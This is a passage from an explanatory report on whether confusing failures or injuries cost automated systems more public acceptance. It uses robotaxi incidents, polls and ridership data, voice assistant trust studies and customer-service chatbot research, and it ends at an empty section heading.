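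### Why four cases cannot settle the ranking

| Failure | People hurt | What followed | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | One killed | Uber halted tests in four cities | A backup driver was also at fault |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | One badly injured | Suspended permits, then the end of the programme | The company filed a false report |
| Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | None known | Service resumed the next day | A power cut caused delays everywhere |
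| Apollo Go, Wuhan, 2026 | None reported | Local service suspended, and about three months without new permits nationally | Officials had frozen permits before, over taxi drivers' jobs |

The injury crashes did more damage to the companies involved. Cruise never recovered from its crash, while Waymo was carrying passengers again within a day of its stoppage and Apollo Go within a few months. This is evidence against the claim that one stranding loses more goodwill than one injury. The Wuhan stoppage affected other companies most, though, because it also kept Baidu's rivals from expanding.

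Four cases are too few to separate a pattern from luck. If injuries and stoppages were equally damaging and only chance decided which cases ended worst, the two injury crashes would still have the two worst outcomes one time in six, because there are six ways to pick two cases out of four. The cases also come from two countries with very different governments, and the Uber car was a test vehicle that carried no customers.

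A list of famous cases also leaves out injuries that had little effect. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and federal officials opened an investigation. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* mentions the crash and also reports that Waymo provides nearly half a million paid rides a week. Neither an injury nor a stoppage automatically causes a company to lose its permit. A fair comparison would need every known injury and stoppage, including the many that nobody outside the area heard about.

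### How people assign blame for a crash

Because real cases differ in many ways, researchers have used invented crashes to test whether people judge a car more harshly than a human driver. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) described cars that kill a pedestrian while a human and a machine share control, with one driving and the other watching and able to step in. In some stories, the one driving was on a safe course and the other wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the one driving made the mistake and the other failed to correct it. Participants rated how far each was to blame and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

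When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, participants blamed the one that had made it, and whether that was the human or the machine made no reliable difference. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. In the first two studies, with 786 and 382 people, the human's blame score was about 17 points higher than the machine's. The difference was much smaller in some later studies, and under 3 points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

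People seem to blame the machine less when a human is driving or supervising it. In the second study, a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian scored 75.6. The score for the same mistake was 59.5 if a human was supposed to be watching the car, and 48.5 if the human was driving and the car was supposed to step in. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blame these drivers even when they could not reasonably have avoided the crash.

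This may have helped Uber. Neither the car nor the backup driver braked in time, and Awad and colleagues note that press coverage focused on the distracted driver. Today's robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, so people would probably blame the company more for the same crash. The AAA figures from 2018 may therefore understate how strongly people would react now.

Experiments that compare a self-driving car with an unassisted human driver also find harsher judgements of the car. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people assigned less blame in difficult situations but always blamed the automated vehicle more than the human. *Humans, machines, and double standards* reports two experiments on dilemmas in which someone is bound to be harmed. Participants judged the same action more leniently when a human driver had taken it, though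 the gap narrowed when the researchers made the car seem more human.

These experiments suggest that injuries caused by driverless cars reduce goodwill more than injuries caused by human drivers, which gives companies a reason to fear such injuries. But the experiments compare driverless cars with human drivers, not crashes with stopped cars. Someone who blames a driverless car for a death might also blame it for a blocked street, and the results don't show how many deaths or blocked streets it would take for that person to want the cars gone.

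### Polls and ridership in 2026

Pollsters rarely ask why people accept or reject self-driving cars. For *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, Batur and Pendyala (2026) surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March. About 7% had ridden in a self-driving car, 24.7% said they would be comfortable riding in one alone, and 22% would be comfortable walking or cycling near one. In the same survey, 74% said they want to be able to take control if something goes wrong. That statement and one about communities having a say drew the most agreement. People might want control to avoid a crash or to get out of a stopped car, so the result could reflect either concern.

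The AAA Foundation's research brief *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) has the same problem. Drivers' most frequently reported concern was malfunction, which can mean either a stop or a crash. Comfort with robotaxis fell from 2019 to 2025, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose.

People who have ridden in self-driving cars are much more positive about them. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were roughly three times more likely than non-riders to feel comfortable riding alone, and the gap was wider in the Pew survey that Bishop reported. In JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), riders' satisfaction was 8.53 out of 10, and 76% of riders were confident in the technology, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of the general public. CBT News' *New J.D. Power study reveals most consumers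 still uneasy about robotaxis* reported that in the previous year's study, 47% of riders had gained trust during a ride and 2% had lost it.

If ordinary rides often went badly, more than 2% of riders would have lost trust. The low share fits the prediction that experience makes people discount rare failures, whether stoppages or injury crashes. But riders were probably keener on the cars than other people to begin with, and those who had one terrible ride may not answer rider surveys. These studies also predate the mass stoppages.

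Satisfied riders still have doubts about what would happen if something went wrong. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people in China in late 2025, most of whom had used Apollo Go. They liked the low price and consistent driving, but complained that the cars were too cautious, coped badly with unusual road conditions and left them unsure what to do in an emergency. Eight of the 18 had ridden in Wuhan a few months before the cars there stopped.

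Support for robotaxis was higher in areas that Waymo served, according to a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers that Kothari reported in January 2026. In those areas, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% of those in Waymo's areas would let their children ride, compared with 12% elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that stopped cars turn a city against robotaxis, although Waymo may have chosen cities where people were already more supportive.

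The USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents conducted between February and May. Only 9% rated driverless cars safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport, though the 12% for Uber and Lyft was not significantly different. Twenty-three per cent rated driverless cars safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Five per cent had used a driverless service in the past year.

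National polls show mixed changes in opinion. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people had fallen by seven points since 2023, but the share who think it drives better had hardly changed. In another Gallup poll, which the Miami Herald reported, 13% called driverless vehicles the safest option, down from 18% in 2018. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Waymo's impression score, which reflects how favourably people see a brand, fell during the year, while more people said they would consider using the service. Stoppages could have had this effect, since a resident can be fed up with blocked streets and still want a ride home, but so could crashes or arguments about jobs.

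Waymo's use has kept growing, from an estimated 250,000 paid trips a week in April 2025 to 450,000 late that year, according to The Daily Upside's *Robotaxis Break Through Rider Resistance as Operators Vie for Dominance* (2025). Riders chose it even though a typical Waymo trip cost 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft. Kothari's figure of nearly half a million came about six weeks after the San Francisco blackout, so the stoppage had not caused any visible collapse in use.

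YipitData (2026), a company that analyses customers' receipts, followed 268 early Waymo users in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. They averaged 22.8 ride-hailing trips of all kinds in the first half of 2025 and 25.3 in the first half of 2026. Among Uber customers in the same places who had never ridden in a Waymo, the average fell from 12.9 to 11.4. The early users took ride-hailing trips unusually often, but they show no sign of having given up ride-hailing after the blackout.

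Total trips are a poor measure of how many riders quit, because a company that adds cars and cities can lose customers and still grow. If 10,000 of a service's 100,000 regular riders leave after getting stuck and 30,000 new people sign up in the same period, the service reports growth of 20%. Waymo's growth shows that stoppages have not outweighed what attracts people to the cars, but it can't be used to determine how many riders have quit because of stoppages.

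### Fewer crashes or fewer blocked streets

Robotaxi companies mainly argue that human drivers kill and injure many people and that their cars crash much less, so each trip that moves from a human driver to a robotaxi prevents some harm. According to The Daily Upside, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer crashes over roughly 100 million miles than human drivers would be expected to have. By this reasoning, a blocked junction does little harm in comparison, and delaying the cars until they never block one would mean more crashes in the meantime. The argument doesn't depend on whether the public currently agrees with it.

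Safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks the companies' safety figures leave out much of what people care about, such as robotaxis blocking fire trucks, honking at each other in a parking lot at night, taking up residents' parking spaces, and having trouble with flooded roads. He argues that such problems erode trust even if every safety figure is right. He also thinks the figures rest on some overly favourable assumptions, and he objects especially to leaving out crashes for which a company considers itself not mostly at fault.

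One of his examples is a Waymo in the Bay Area that could not handle a road closed by a grass fire. It had a passenger inside, and a police officer had to get in and move it. Koopman considers this a foreseeable failure, because grass fires are common in California and a safety standard for autonomous vehicles has mentioned wildfires since 2020. He suggests asking five things after any such disruption:

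- whether the company admitted it and published a specific plan to improve
- whether it was foreseeable
- whether it will recur when the fleet is ten or a thousand times larger
- whether the company compensated the people who bore the cost
- whether it faced at least the consequences a human driver would have

Koopman's questions are mostly about fairness. A neighbour who loses half an hour behind a stopped car is delayed by a service that someone else is using, and nobody asked them first. The neighbour also benefits if the cars crash less, but can't see the crashes that didn't happen. The description–experience gap also applies here, because residents experience the blocked street but learn about the lower crash rate only from the company's figures, which they may distrust if they distrust the company.

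His list is mixed evidence for the claim about strandings, because it also includes cars that fail to stop for pedestrians and a car that drove past a stopped school bus. People who object to those failures are objecting to the risk of injury. The reader who objected that Koopman's essay should also count disruption by human drivers gave assaults by ride-hailing drivers as an example. The Los Angeles survey gives this example some support, because 21% of women rated driverless services safe from harassment, compared with 13% for services with a driver.

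Part of the disagreement is not about evidence, because the companies are mostly saying what should decide whether the cars are allowed, while Koopman is mostly predicting what will. A city could be better off with robotaxis and still ban them. Koopman's prediction could hold even if the cars were far safer than human drivers, and how much safer people want them to be is a separate question.

### Data that would separate the two positions

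Robotaxi companies already hold the most useful data on riders. They know who sat in a stopped car, for how long, and whether that person booked again. Comparing those riders with others who took similar trips on the same evening without a stop would show how much a stranding affects later bookings, and the same comparison for minor crashes would show which has the larger effect. JD Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* is a partial substitute. It covers six cities and in 2026 added questions about how riders see remote support, but a survey can't follow people who have stopped riding as reliably as booking records can.

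For residents, researchers would need to poll the same people every few months in several cities, so that they already had answers when something went wrong. They could then compare a city that had a stoppage with one that did not:

effect of the stoppage = change in the affected city − change in the comparison city

If support fell from 60% to 52% in the affected city and from 58% to 55% in the other, the stoppage would account for 5 points of the 8. The AAA surveys had no such comparison, so researchers can't attribute all of the 2018 rise in fear to the Uber crash. They would do the same calculation for injury crashes. California's new reports on stopped cars would also let them check whether support fell most in the places with the most stops or in those with the most injuries.

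An experiment could be quicker. Researchers could describe imaginary robotaxi services to people, vary the number of injuries and the number of hour-long stops at random, and ask whether each service should be allowed in their city. The answers would give an exchange rate:

stops that equal one injury = support lost per injury ÷ support lost per stop

If one injury lowered support by 2 points and one stop lowered it by 0.01, an injury would reduce support as much as 200 stops. A company with 1,000 stops for every injury would then lose more support from stops than from injuries, and Koopman would be right to worry about stops even though each one has very little effect. If there were only 50 stops for every injury, the companies would be right to put crashes first. People who read about a stop may underestimate what it is like to sit through one, so the experiment would measure the reactions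 of non-riders and voters better than those of passengers.

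## Voice assistants that do not understand

People who stop talking to a smart speaker are almost never afraid that it will hurt them. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant play music, set timers and answer questions, and their failures usually mean the wrong song or no song. Any acceptance they lose through failure is therefore lost almost entirely through confusion, whereas with robotaxis it is hard to separate annoyance at a stopped car from fear of a crash. But voice assistants cause too few injuries for researchers to use them to test whether confusion reduces acceptance more than injury does.

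### From a failed request to a timer

A voice assistant handles a request in stages. It listens for a wake word such as "Alexa", turns the sound that follows into text, matches the text to something it can do, and then does it. Any stage can fail, but the user hears only the final reply.

Some mistaken replies show users what went wrong. For *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected examples from users, one of whom asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, and got the temperature in Marietta, Georgia. Another user had set up a routine called "wake up the twins", which had worked before, but this time the assistant replied, "Sorry, I don't know that." That user could not tell whether the microphone, the software or the saved routine was at fault.

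When a voice assistant does not understand them, people usually rephrase the request. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 people who had regularly used an assistant for at least a month. Most were British, and ten used Siri. All had learned to speak differently to their assistant by dropping words, slowing down, exaggerating their pronunciation or changing their accent. A typical user began with a natural question, such as whether to take an umbrella, and simplified it until the forecast came up.

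Rewording a request helps only if the wording caused the failure. Half of the 14 participants said they did not know what their assistant could do, so they could not tell a badly phrased request from an impossible one. Most were also unsure whether it learned from them. Participants with little technical knowledge tended to blame themselves for failures, and one said a failure made him feel "really stupid". Those who understood the difficulty of speech recognition blamed the software, expected less of it and kept trying.

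Most people made up their minds about an assistant after it had failed two to six times at an important task. Sarah, a magazine editor, gave Siri the benefit of the doubt before concluding, "you're always going to be rubbish". After that, people either used the assistant only for simple jobs such as reminders or, like Sarah, largely gave up on it. Allan, a PhD student, stopped trying to book cinema tickets through Siri. Most would not let an assistant place a phone call, in case it rang the wrong person.

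Two failures are weak evidence about an assistant if its failures are random. If it gets a certain kind of request right 80% of the time, four of every 100 people who try it twice will see it fail both times, and if they stop there, they will never see the successes that might have changed their minds. But failures aren't random when the software can't process someone's accent. Four of the five women in Luger and Sellen's study said their assistant could not reliably recognise their voices. For them, two failures were probably a good indication of what would come next.

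Luger and Sellen conducted their interviews in late 2014 and early 2015, when assistants were much weaker than they are now. They spoke only to regular users, so they missed anyone who had given up using them completely.

### When speaking is worth the trouble

Going back to timers may simply be good judgement. Suppose that speaking a request takes *v* seconds and doing the job by hand takes *h* seconds. If the assistant gets it wrong, the person spends *c* seconds sorting out the mistake and then does the job by hand. With a success rate of *p*, speaking saves time on average if

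*v* + (1 − *p*)(*h* + *c*) < *h*

which is the same as

*p* > (*v* + *c*) / (*h* + *c*)

| Invented example | By voice | By hand | Sorting out a mistake | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a timer | 3 seconds | 15 seconds | nothing | 20% |
| Texting a colleague | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 78% |
| Sending money | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 97% |

An assistant that gets 70% of all requests right is worth using for timers but for none of the other tasks in the table. At 90%, it is worth using for texts too. Someone who cuts back to timers is not necessarily showing learned helplessness, since they would go back to texting by voice as soon as they thought the assistant was good enough.

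The formula also fits the main reason Luger and Sellen's users gave for having an assistant, which was to do things while their hands were busy. If someone has to wash dough off their hands first, texting by hand might take 90 seconds, and the success rate they need from the assistant falls to 47%. But the same people were also cycling, driving or minding children, and a failure forced them to stop and pick up the phone. They counted that as a failure of the assistant and rarely forgave repeated failures, unless they had a strong reason to persist. Andy, a telecare adviser, bought an iPhone to find uses for Siri that would help his clients, who had physical and mental health problems, and he tolerated more errors than most.

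### Which failures cost the most trust

By the early 2020s, speech recognition had improved, and users seemed more forgiving. Baughan and colleagues, most of them at Google, gathered 199 failures from 107 people who used an assistant at least weekly. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds by the stage at which the request went wrong, and interviewed 12 other users. They then asked 268 people to imagine one failure of each kind and rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence that the assistant could respond accurately and that its makers had designed it to do what users want.

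| Kind of failure | Example from a user | Can respond accurately | Designed to do what users want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps listening too long | The user gave up and turned off the lights by hand | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Doesn't respond to the wake word | A request for a ten-minute timer got no answer | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Gets the words wrong | Marietta instead of Murrieta | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Listens, then does nothing | The lights on the speaker spun and went out | 43.2 | 50.7 |
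| Gives wrong information | The user drove to a restaurant that had already closed | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| Starts up when nobody called it | It interrupted a conference call | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Picks the wrong meaning | Asked the age of a fighter named Johnny Walker, it gave the founding date of the whisky company | 62.6 | 67.9 |

The two failures that scored worst leave the user waiting while nothing happens. Both scored worse than wrong information, even though wrong information can send someone on a pointless drive. Baughan and colleagues think people lose more trust when they feel their time was wasted and less when they understand what went wrong. When the assistant picked the wrong meaning, users tended to blame their own phrasing. The researchers' explanation doesn't fit every failure, because people can usually see that the assistant got their words wrong, and that failure still scored near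 the bottom.

People's confidence that the assistant would not harm them was lowest after it gave wrong information, at 53.6, compared with 61.8 after it failed to respond to its wake word. People therefore judged an assistant that didn't respond as less capable than one that gave wrong information, but safer. The survey ranks the failures but can't show how much each one reduced trust, because nobody rated the assistant before a failure.

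After a failure, the same people also rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the assistant with three tasks. The average ratings were 3.29 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a colleague and 1.56 for transferring money. Again, there were no ratings without a failure for comparison, and many people would probably not let even a perfectly reliable assistant move their money.

In the interviews, people often stopped using the assistant for tasks it had failed at, kept using it for others, and later tried the failed tasks again. One dialled her contacts by hand for a while after the assistant got a name wrong, then went back to asking it when she was walking to the car with her keys in her hand. Another had trouble dictating text messages and now rarely does it. People who thought the assistant had failed because they were speaking another language stopped using it in that language. One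 of them could never get it to play songs in Spanish or French and decided that it could not understand what they said in a different language.

Luger and Sellen found that people abandoned harder tasks, but Baughan and colleagues point out that their own participants often returned to such tasks. The assistants had improved by then, but these participants also used them several times a week, so they had already decided the assistants were worth having.

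### Speakers that people forget

Someone who has just bought a smart speaker may give up on it more easily. *Once a kind friend is now a thing* (Cho, Lee and Lee, 2019) followed eight households using an Amazon Echo, a speaker with Alexa built in, for the first time. Over 12 weeks of diaries, surveys and interviews, the households lost interest and came to use the speaker very little.

Cho and colleagues connected this to the families' expectations, which were shaped by the voice interface, the speaker's physical form and its being installed at home. Misunderstood requests are therefore at most part of the explanation, and fading novelty is probably another. All but one of Luger and Sellen's users started by playing with their assistant, asking it for jokes or songs, and their interest dipped once the amusement wore off, as it would even with an assistant that made no mistakes. The jokes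 also led people to expect more intelligence than the software had, which made its later failures more disappointing.

A drop in a household's total use can also hide differences between its members. *He Is Just Like Me* (2020) studied 18 families through interviews and the activity logs of their Google Home speakers. It found that adults and children used the speakers very differently over the long term. If the children get bored and the parents keep setting timers, total use falls even though nobody has lost trust in the speaker.

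People also give up voice assistants for reasons that have little to do with being misunderstood. *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, 2026) lists privacy and intrusive adverts alongside poor performance, and *5 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Google Home Speakers* (Wait, 2026) includes changing priorities. Both are journalists' lists rather than counts, so they don't show which reason is most common.

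The best evidence that failures matter is that people stop using voice assistants for some tasks but not others. Someone who is worried about privacy or tired of adverts has reason to stop using the speaker altogether. The person who stopped dictating messages but kept opening apps by voice had the same phone and the same adverts for both tasks, but dictation had failed. Researchers could test this on a larger scale with activity logs like those from the 18 families. If requests to send texts fell in the week after a failed text while requests for music held steady, the failure would be the likely cause.

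### Assistants rebuilt on language models

Amazon and Google are replacing their assistants with Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, which are built on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. The older assistants mostly matched requests to a limited set of commands, so people had to learn the right words. A language model can interpret many more ways of saying the same thing, so people should need to reword their requests less often.

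A voice assistant can interpret a request only if it receives roughly the right words. Baughan and colleagues noted that language models were scoring up to 99% on some standard tests while users still distrusted their assistants. The tests use tidy written text, whereas people at home talk over barking dogs and restart their sentences. At least 69 of the 199 failures they collected happened before the assistant had a usable request to interpret, for example because it missed the wake word or cut the speaker off. The researchers asked for particular kinds of failure, so the share in everyday use could be quite different.

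Many complaints about the new assistants concern the simple jobs people still used the old ones for. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), Martin Thalberg, who has used Alexa for years, explains why he turned Alexa+ off after a week. The old Alexa often annoyed him, but it was useful for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and the radio, and he thinks Amazon has spoiled exactly what used to work.

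Google's users had similar complaints. They were still unhappy after an August 2026 update improved the controls for music and lighting, according to Morgan (2026) in *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls*. TechRadar's *I just hope this all gets fixed soon* reported complaints about "missing and broken features". In November, Keverenge (2026) called lights and timers "recurring headaches" in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*. Google had just fixed a rare fault that left people without the sleep timer they had asked for.

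Keverenge's *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (2026) describes a second November update that dealt with two faults likely to confuse people. Gemini sometimes lost track of a conversation, so a person who had just turned off the living room lights could not simply ask to have them back on. It also sometimes replied that nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music. The person can hear that this is wrong, but arguing with the speaker won't help, so they have to use the volume button or unplug it.

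Google has also made Gemini refuse fewer requests and ask which device the user means when several match. Asking is a better repair than apologizing because the user's answer changes the outcome. It may not win back much trust, because picking the wrong meaning damaged trust the least of any failure in the 2023 survey. Baughan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people thought better of an assistant that corrected a real mistake and worse of one that made an unneeded correction, so unnecessary questions could irritate people.

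Keverenge reported that by late November some users were warming to Gemini for Home, mainly because it had become faster. Morgan (2026) was also more positive in *Google's latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* than in August. These reports describe faults without measuring how often they happen, and people whose lights work have little reason to post about it. They show what kinds of failure annoy people, but not whether the new assistants fail more often than the old ones.

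### What the usage figures can show

Amazon (2026), however, says that hundreds of millions of customers are using the new Alexa and that they talk to it two to three times more than before. Rijo (2026) reports in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* that there is nearly twice as much conversation on Amazon's television devices.

Some of that extra talk could be people repeating themselves. If each attempt fails with probability *f* and people keep trying until they succeed, then

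average attempts per request = 1 / (1 − *f*)

If people talked to the new Alexa twice as much only because they were repeating failed requests, half of all their attempts would have to fail, even if the old Alexa had never failed. If they talked three times as much for the same reason, two in three would have to fail. Few people would put up with that for long, so most of the increase is probably real extra use.

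The number of customers is weaker evidence of acceptance, because many of them paid nothing extra and may not have chosen the change. Hively (2026) reports in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Alexa+ is free to Amazon Prime members, and Rijo reports that it is now on every Fire TV device in the US. People who turn it off, like Thalberg, are no longer counted in the average, which makes users look more enthusiastic. Amazon also published its figures while launching new speakers.

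Still, the simple jobs alone add up to a lot of use. At the Japanese launch of Alexa+ in October 2026, Amazon reported nearly 30 billion exchanges with Alexa in Japan over three years (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). In the past year, people there used it for more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions, such as switching on lights or air conditioning, and over 520 million hours of music. People would not use Alexa this much nine years after its launch in the country if they found it useless. The narrowing of use therefore looks more like people finding the jobs an assistant does well than gradually rejecting voice assistants.

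### How cheap it is to leave

People can easily stop using a voice assistant. Someone whose speaker misunderstands them can get up and press the light switch, and nobody needs to know they've given up on it. Lu, stuck on the expressway in Wuhan, had to call the police. Even a minor annoyance can therefore be enough to make someone stop using a speaker, so a fall in use is weaker evidence of how bad the failures were than the same fall would be for a service people depend on.

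Returning to a voice assistant is as easy as quitting one, which helps explain why people in the interviews often tried again after a short break. The failures don't bother anyone outside the house, so neighbours have nothing to complain about and regulators have little reason to step in. Confusion at home leads people to quit, but it doesn't lead to the bans and frozen permits that followed when driverless cars stopped in the street.

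Giving up a voice assistant is harder for people who have connected their lights and heating to it, and hardest for those who cannot easily reach a switch, such as some of Andy's clients. Unhappy Google users have been able to avoid Gemini by keeping the old Assistant, but Google will switch it off on home devices on 2 August 2027, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*. Walker (2026), in *Poll*, reports that several readers did not see the change as an upgrade. Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, has already switched and considers the old Assistant long past its prime.

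People who want the old Assistant back still want a voice assistant, but they prefer one whose limits they have already learned to going through the misunderstandings again with a new one. If many of them buy another company's speakers next summer, that would be stronger evidence of rejection than their comments, because they would be spending money to switch.

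## Automated customer service with no way to reach a person

Someone who gives up on a bank's chatbot while disputing a wrong charge still has the charge on their account. Only the bank can remove it, and switching banks won't recover the money. When a service bot fails, as when a robotaxi stops, only the company can end the failure, whereas people can easily quit using a smart speaker.

*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a June 2023 report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), includes several customer complaints to the agency. In one, a credit card payment was due that day, and the company's virtual assistant kept sending the customer in circles. The customer could not reach anyone who could take the payment, and expected a late fee and damage to a good credit record.

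### How a bot traps a customer

Customers can get stuck when a chatbot misreads their problem. In 2023 much of the finance industry used simple chatbots that matched keywords or menu choices to a small set of prepared replies. To dispute a charge, a customer had to use words that the software linked to disputes. Someone who typed "I never bought this" might get instructions for viewing recent purchases instead. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau noted that people with limited English have particular trouble finding the right words.

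A bot that can only look things up in the bank's records will answer a complaint about a wrong record by repeating that record. One complainant received a debt collection notice from a company where they had no account. The company's phone menu asked for account details, and its online chat kept telling them to log in. The CFPB calls this a "doom loop" and says it often happens when a problem falls outside what the bot can do.

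A doom loop is a helplessness failure if the company offers no handoff to an employee. Even reaching an employee may not help. When one customer disputed a transaction, a chat agent promised to open a dispute and credit the account within 48 hours, but never opened it. A second agent admitted this, made the same promise and could not give a case number. Two days later nothing had happened, and the customer was talking to a third. The CFPB warns that employees who have to follow a strict script can be as inflexible as chatbots. Customers need to reach someone with the authority to fix the problem.

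A bot built on a large language model may correctly identify a mistaken charge, but it can't refund the money unless the company has authorized it to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned that such bots sometimes give wrong information that users don't recognize as wrong.

Companies save money by keeping customers away from staff. The CFPB cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction, or $8 billion a year. It adds that some companies may choose automation because a machine is less likely to waive a fee or negotiate. Customers seldom know how hard it is to reach a person until something goes wrong, so a bank that pays for better service has trouble attracting customers with it.

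Complaints show what can go wrong but not how often. About 98 million people in the US used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The CFPB cites a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% needed a human after it failed. By October 2022, nearly 32 million customers had used Erica, Bank of America's chatbot, more than a billion times, or about 30 times each on average. They are unlikely to have kept returning if it had failed them four times out of five. Many of those uses were probably simple, such as checking a balance, and the CFPB says chatbots can handle basic questions but do worse as problems become more complex.

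### What the containment rate hides

Companies often judge a service bot by its containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach a human:

containment rate = contacts that never reach a human ÷ all contacts

Counting the chats that end without reaching staff treats a customer whose problem the bot solved the same as a customer who gave up. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company in a month, each with one problem, and staff solve 90% of the problems that reach them. The company then moves the "speak to a person" button from the first screen of the chat to the end of a long menu.

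| Invented example | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 300 | 360 |
| Customer gives up | 100 | 340 |
| Customer reaches staff | 600 | 300 |
| Staff solve the problem | 540 | 270 |
| **Containment rate** | **40%** | **70%** |
| **Problems solved** | **840** | **630** |

Hiding the button that connects customers to an employee makes the bot look much better. The bot solves 60 more problems, because some people who would have gone straight to an employee find they didn't need one. But 240 more customers give up, and the company solves 210 fewer problems in total.

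If each conversation with staff costs $5, the company saves $1,500 a month, or about $7 for each extra unsolved problem. It loses money overall if its future profit from those customers falls by more than $7 each on average. The saving shows up in this month's accounts, but the lost business may take a year to appear, and the company may not connect it with the button.

Customers who keep trying can raise the containment rate further. If 100 of the 340 who gave up try the bot twice more and fail both times, the company records 1,200 contacts, of which 900 never reached a human. The rate rises to 75%, although the bot has solved no more problems.

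A high containment rate can also be a good sign. If the company had improved the bot so that it solved 650 problems and only 50 customers gave up, the rate would again be 70%, but the company would solve 920 problems in total. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to ask customers whether their problem was solved, including those who left the chat. It couldn't rely on complaints, because customers who feel helpless, like Gelbrich's hotel guests, often don't complain to the company.

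### The same service from a bot and from a person

Customers can think less of a company for using a bot even if the bot works. *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* (Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2023) reports six field and laboratory experiments comparing reactions to bots and to people who provided identical service. In one, a humanoid robot called Pepper took orders at a Dutch coffee shop. According to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023), the researchers also told some people that the chatbot they were using was a human, so any difference in reactions came from the label and not the service.

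Customers were 8.8% less satisfied with a coffee shop and less likely to recommend it when a robot took their order, according to the marketing newsletter Science Says' *How to get people to like your chatbot*. In an online experiment, telling people that they had dealt with a bot lowered their ratings by 8.46%.

Customers believed that the company was using bots to cut costs at their expense. When those served by a bot got a 20% discount, the gap shrank to 0.39%. A bot that was much faster than the human agent scored higher. Castelo had experienced something similar with Expedia. A human agent took several minutes to answer each question about changing a flight, while a bot that Expedia introduced later answered almost instantly.

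Nobody in these experiments got stuck, so the loss of 8 or 9% reflects only the idea of being served by a bot. A customer who cannot find a phone number has much better reason to suspect cost-cutting, and would probably react more strongly, but the experiments didn't test that. They also measured immediate reactions, so they can't show whether anyone took their business elsewhere. Castelo complained that many bots answer few questions and "often just transfer you to a human", but a customer who can't get past a bot would welcome that transfer.

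### Angry customers and a bot called Jamie

Many companies give their bots a name and a face to make them friendlier. *Blame the Bot*, by Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, found that this can backfire with angry customers. The study analysed 461,689 chats from 2016 and 2017 between a mobile phone company's chatbot and customers in one European country. The chatbot had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Customers rated only 7.5% of the chats, with an average of 2.16 stars out of 5.

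Crolic and colleagues counted angry words and how often customers used the bot's name, which they took as a sign of treating it like a person. Angry customers who used the name were less satisfied than angry customers who didn't. Among customers who showed no anger, using the name made no significant difference. The statistical evidence for this pattern was borderline, and customers chose whether to use the name, so the researchers followed up with four experiments.

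In one experiment, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Half were also told that it had come late and that phone staff had passed them from one person to another. Everyone then chatted with one of two bots, either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and wrote as "I". The chat ended with a promise that a representative would be in touch. People given the more infuriating story rated Jamie 2.09 stars on average and the plain bot 2.58. Among the others, the two bots' ratings did not differ significantly.

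Another of the experiments suggests why. Before the chat, people expected more from Jamie (5.50 on a seven-point scale, against 4.94 for the plain bot), but afterwards they thought the two had done about equally well. Angry participants were less willing to buy from the company if they had dealt with Jamie (2.73 against 3.57). When the researchers warned people beforehand that Jamie was just a bot and might not be able to help, they no longer expected more from it.

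In an experiment with 365 people who had all read an infuriating story, giving the bot a name and face hardly affected the company's rating when the bot gave clear answers. When the chat ended only with a promise of further contact, the company scored 4.28 out of 7 with the named bot, Jamie, and 5.06 with the plain bot. This supports the view that leaving people without an answer does more harm than automation as such. But Crolic and colleagues compared bots only with other bots, so they can't show whether a person would have calmed these customers, whom human staff had helped to anger in the stories.

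### When an employee apologises for the robot

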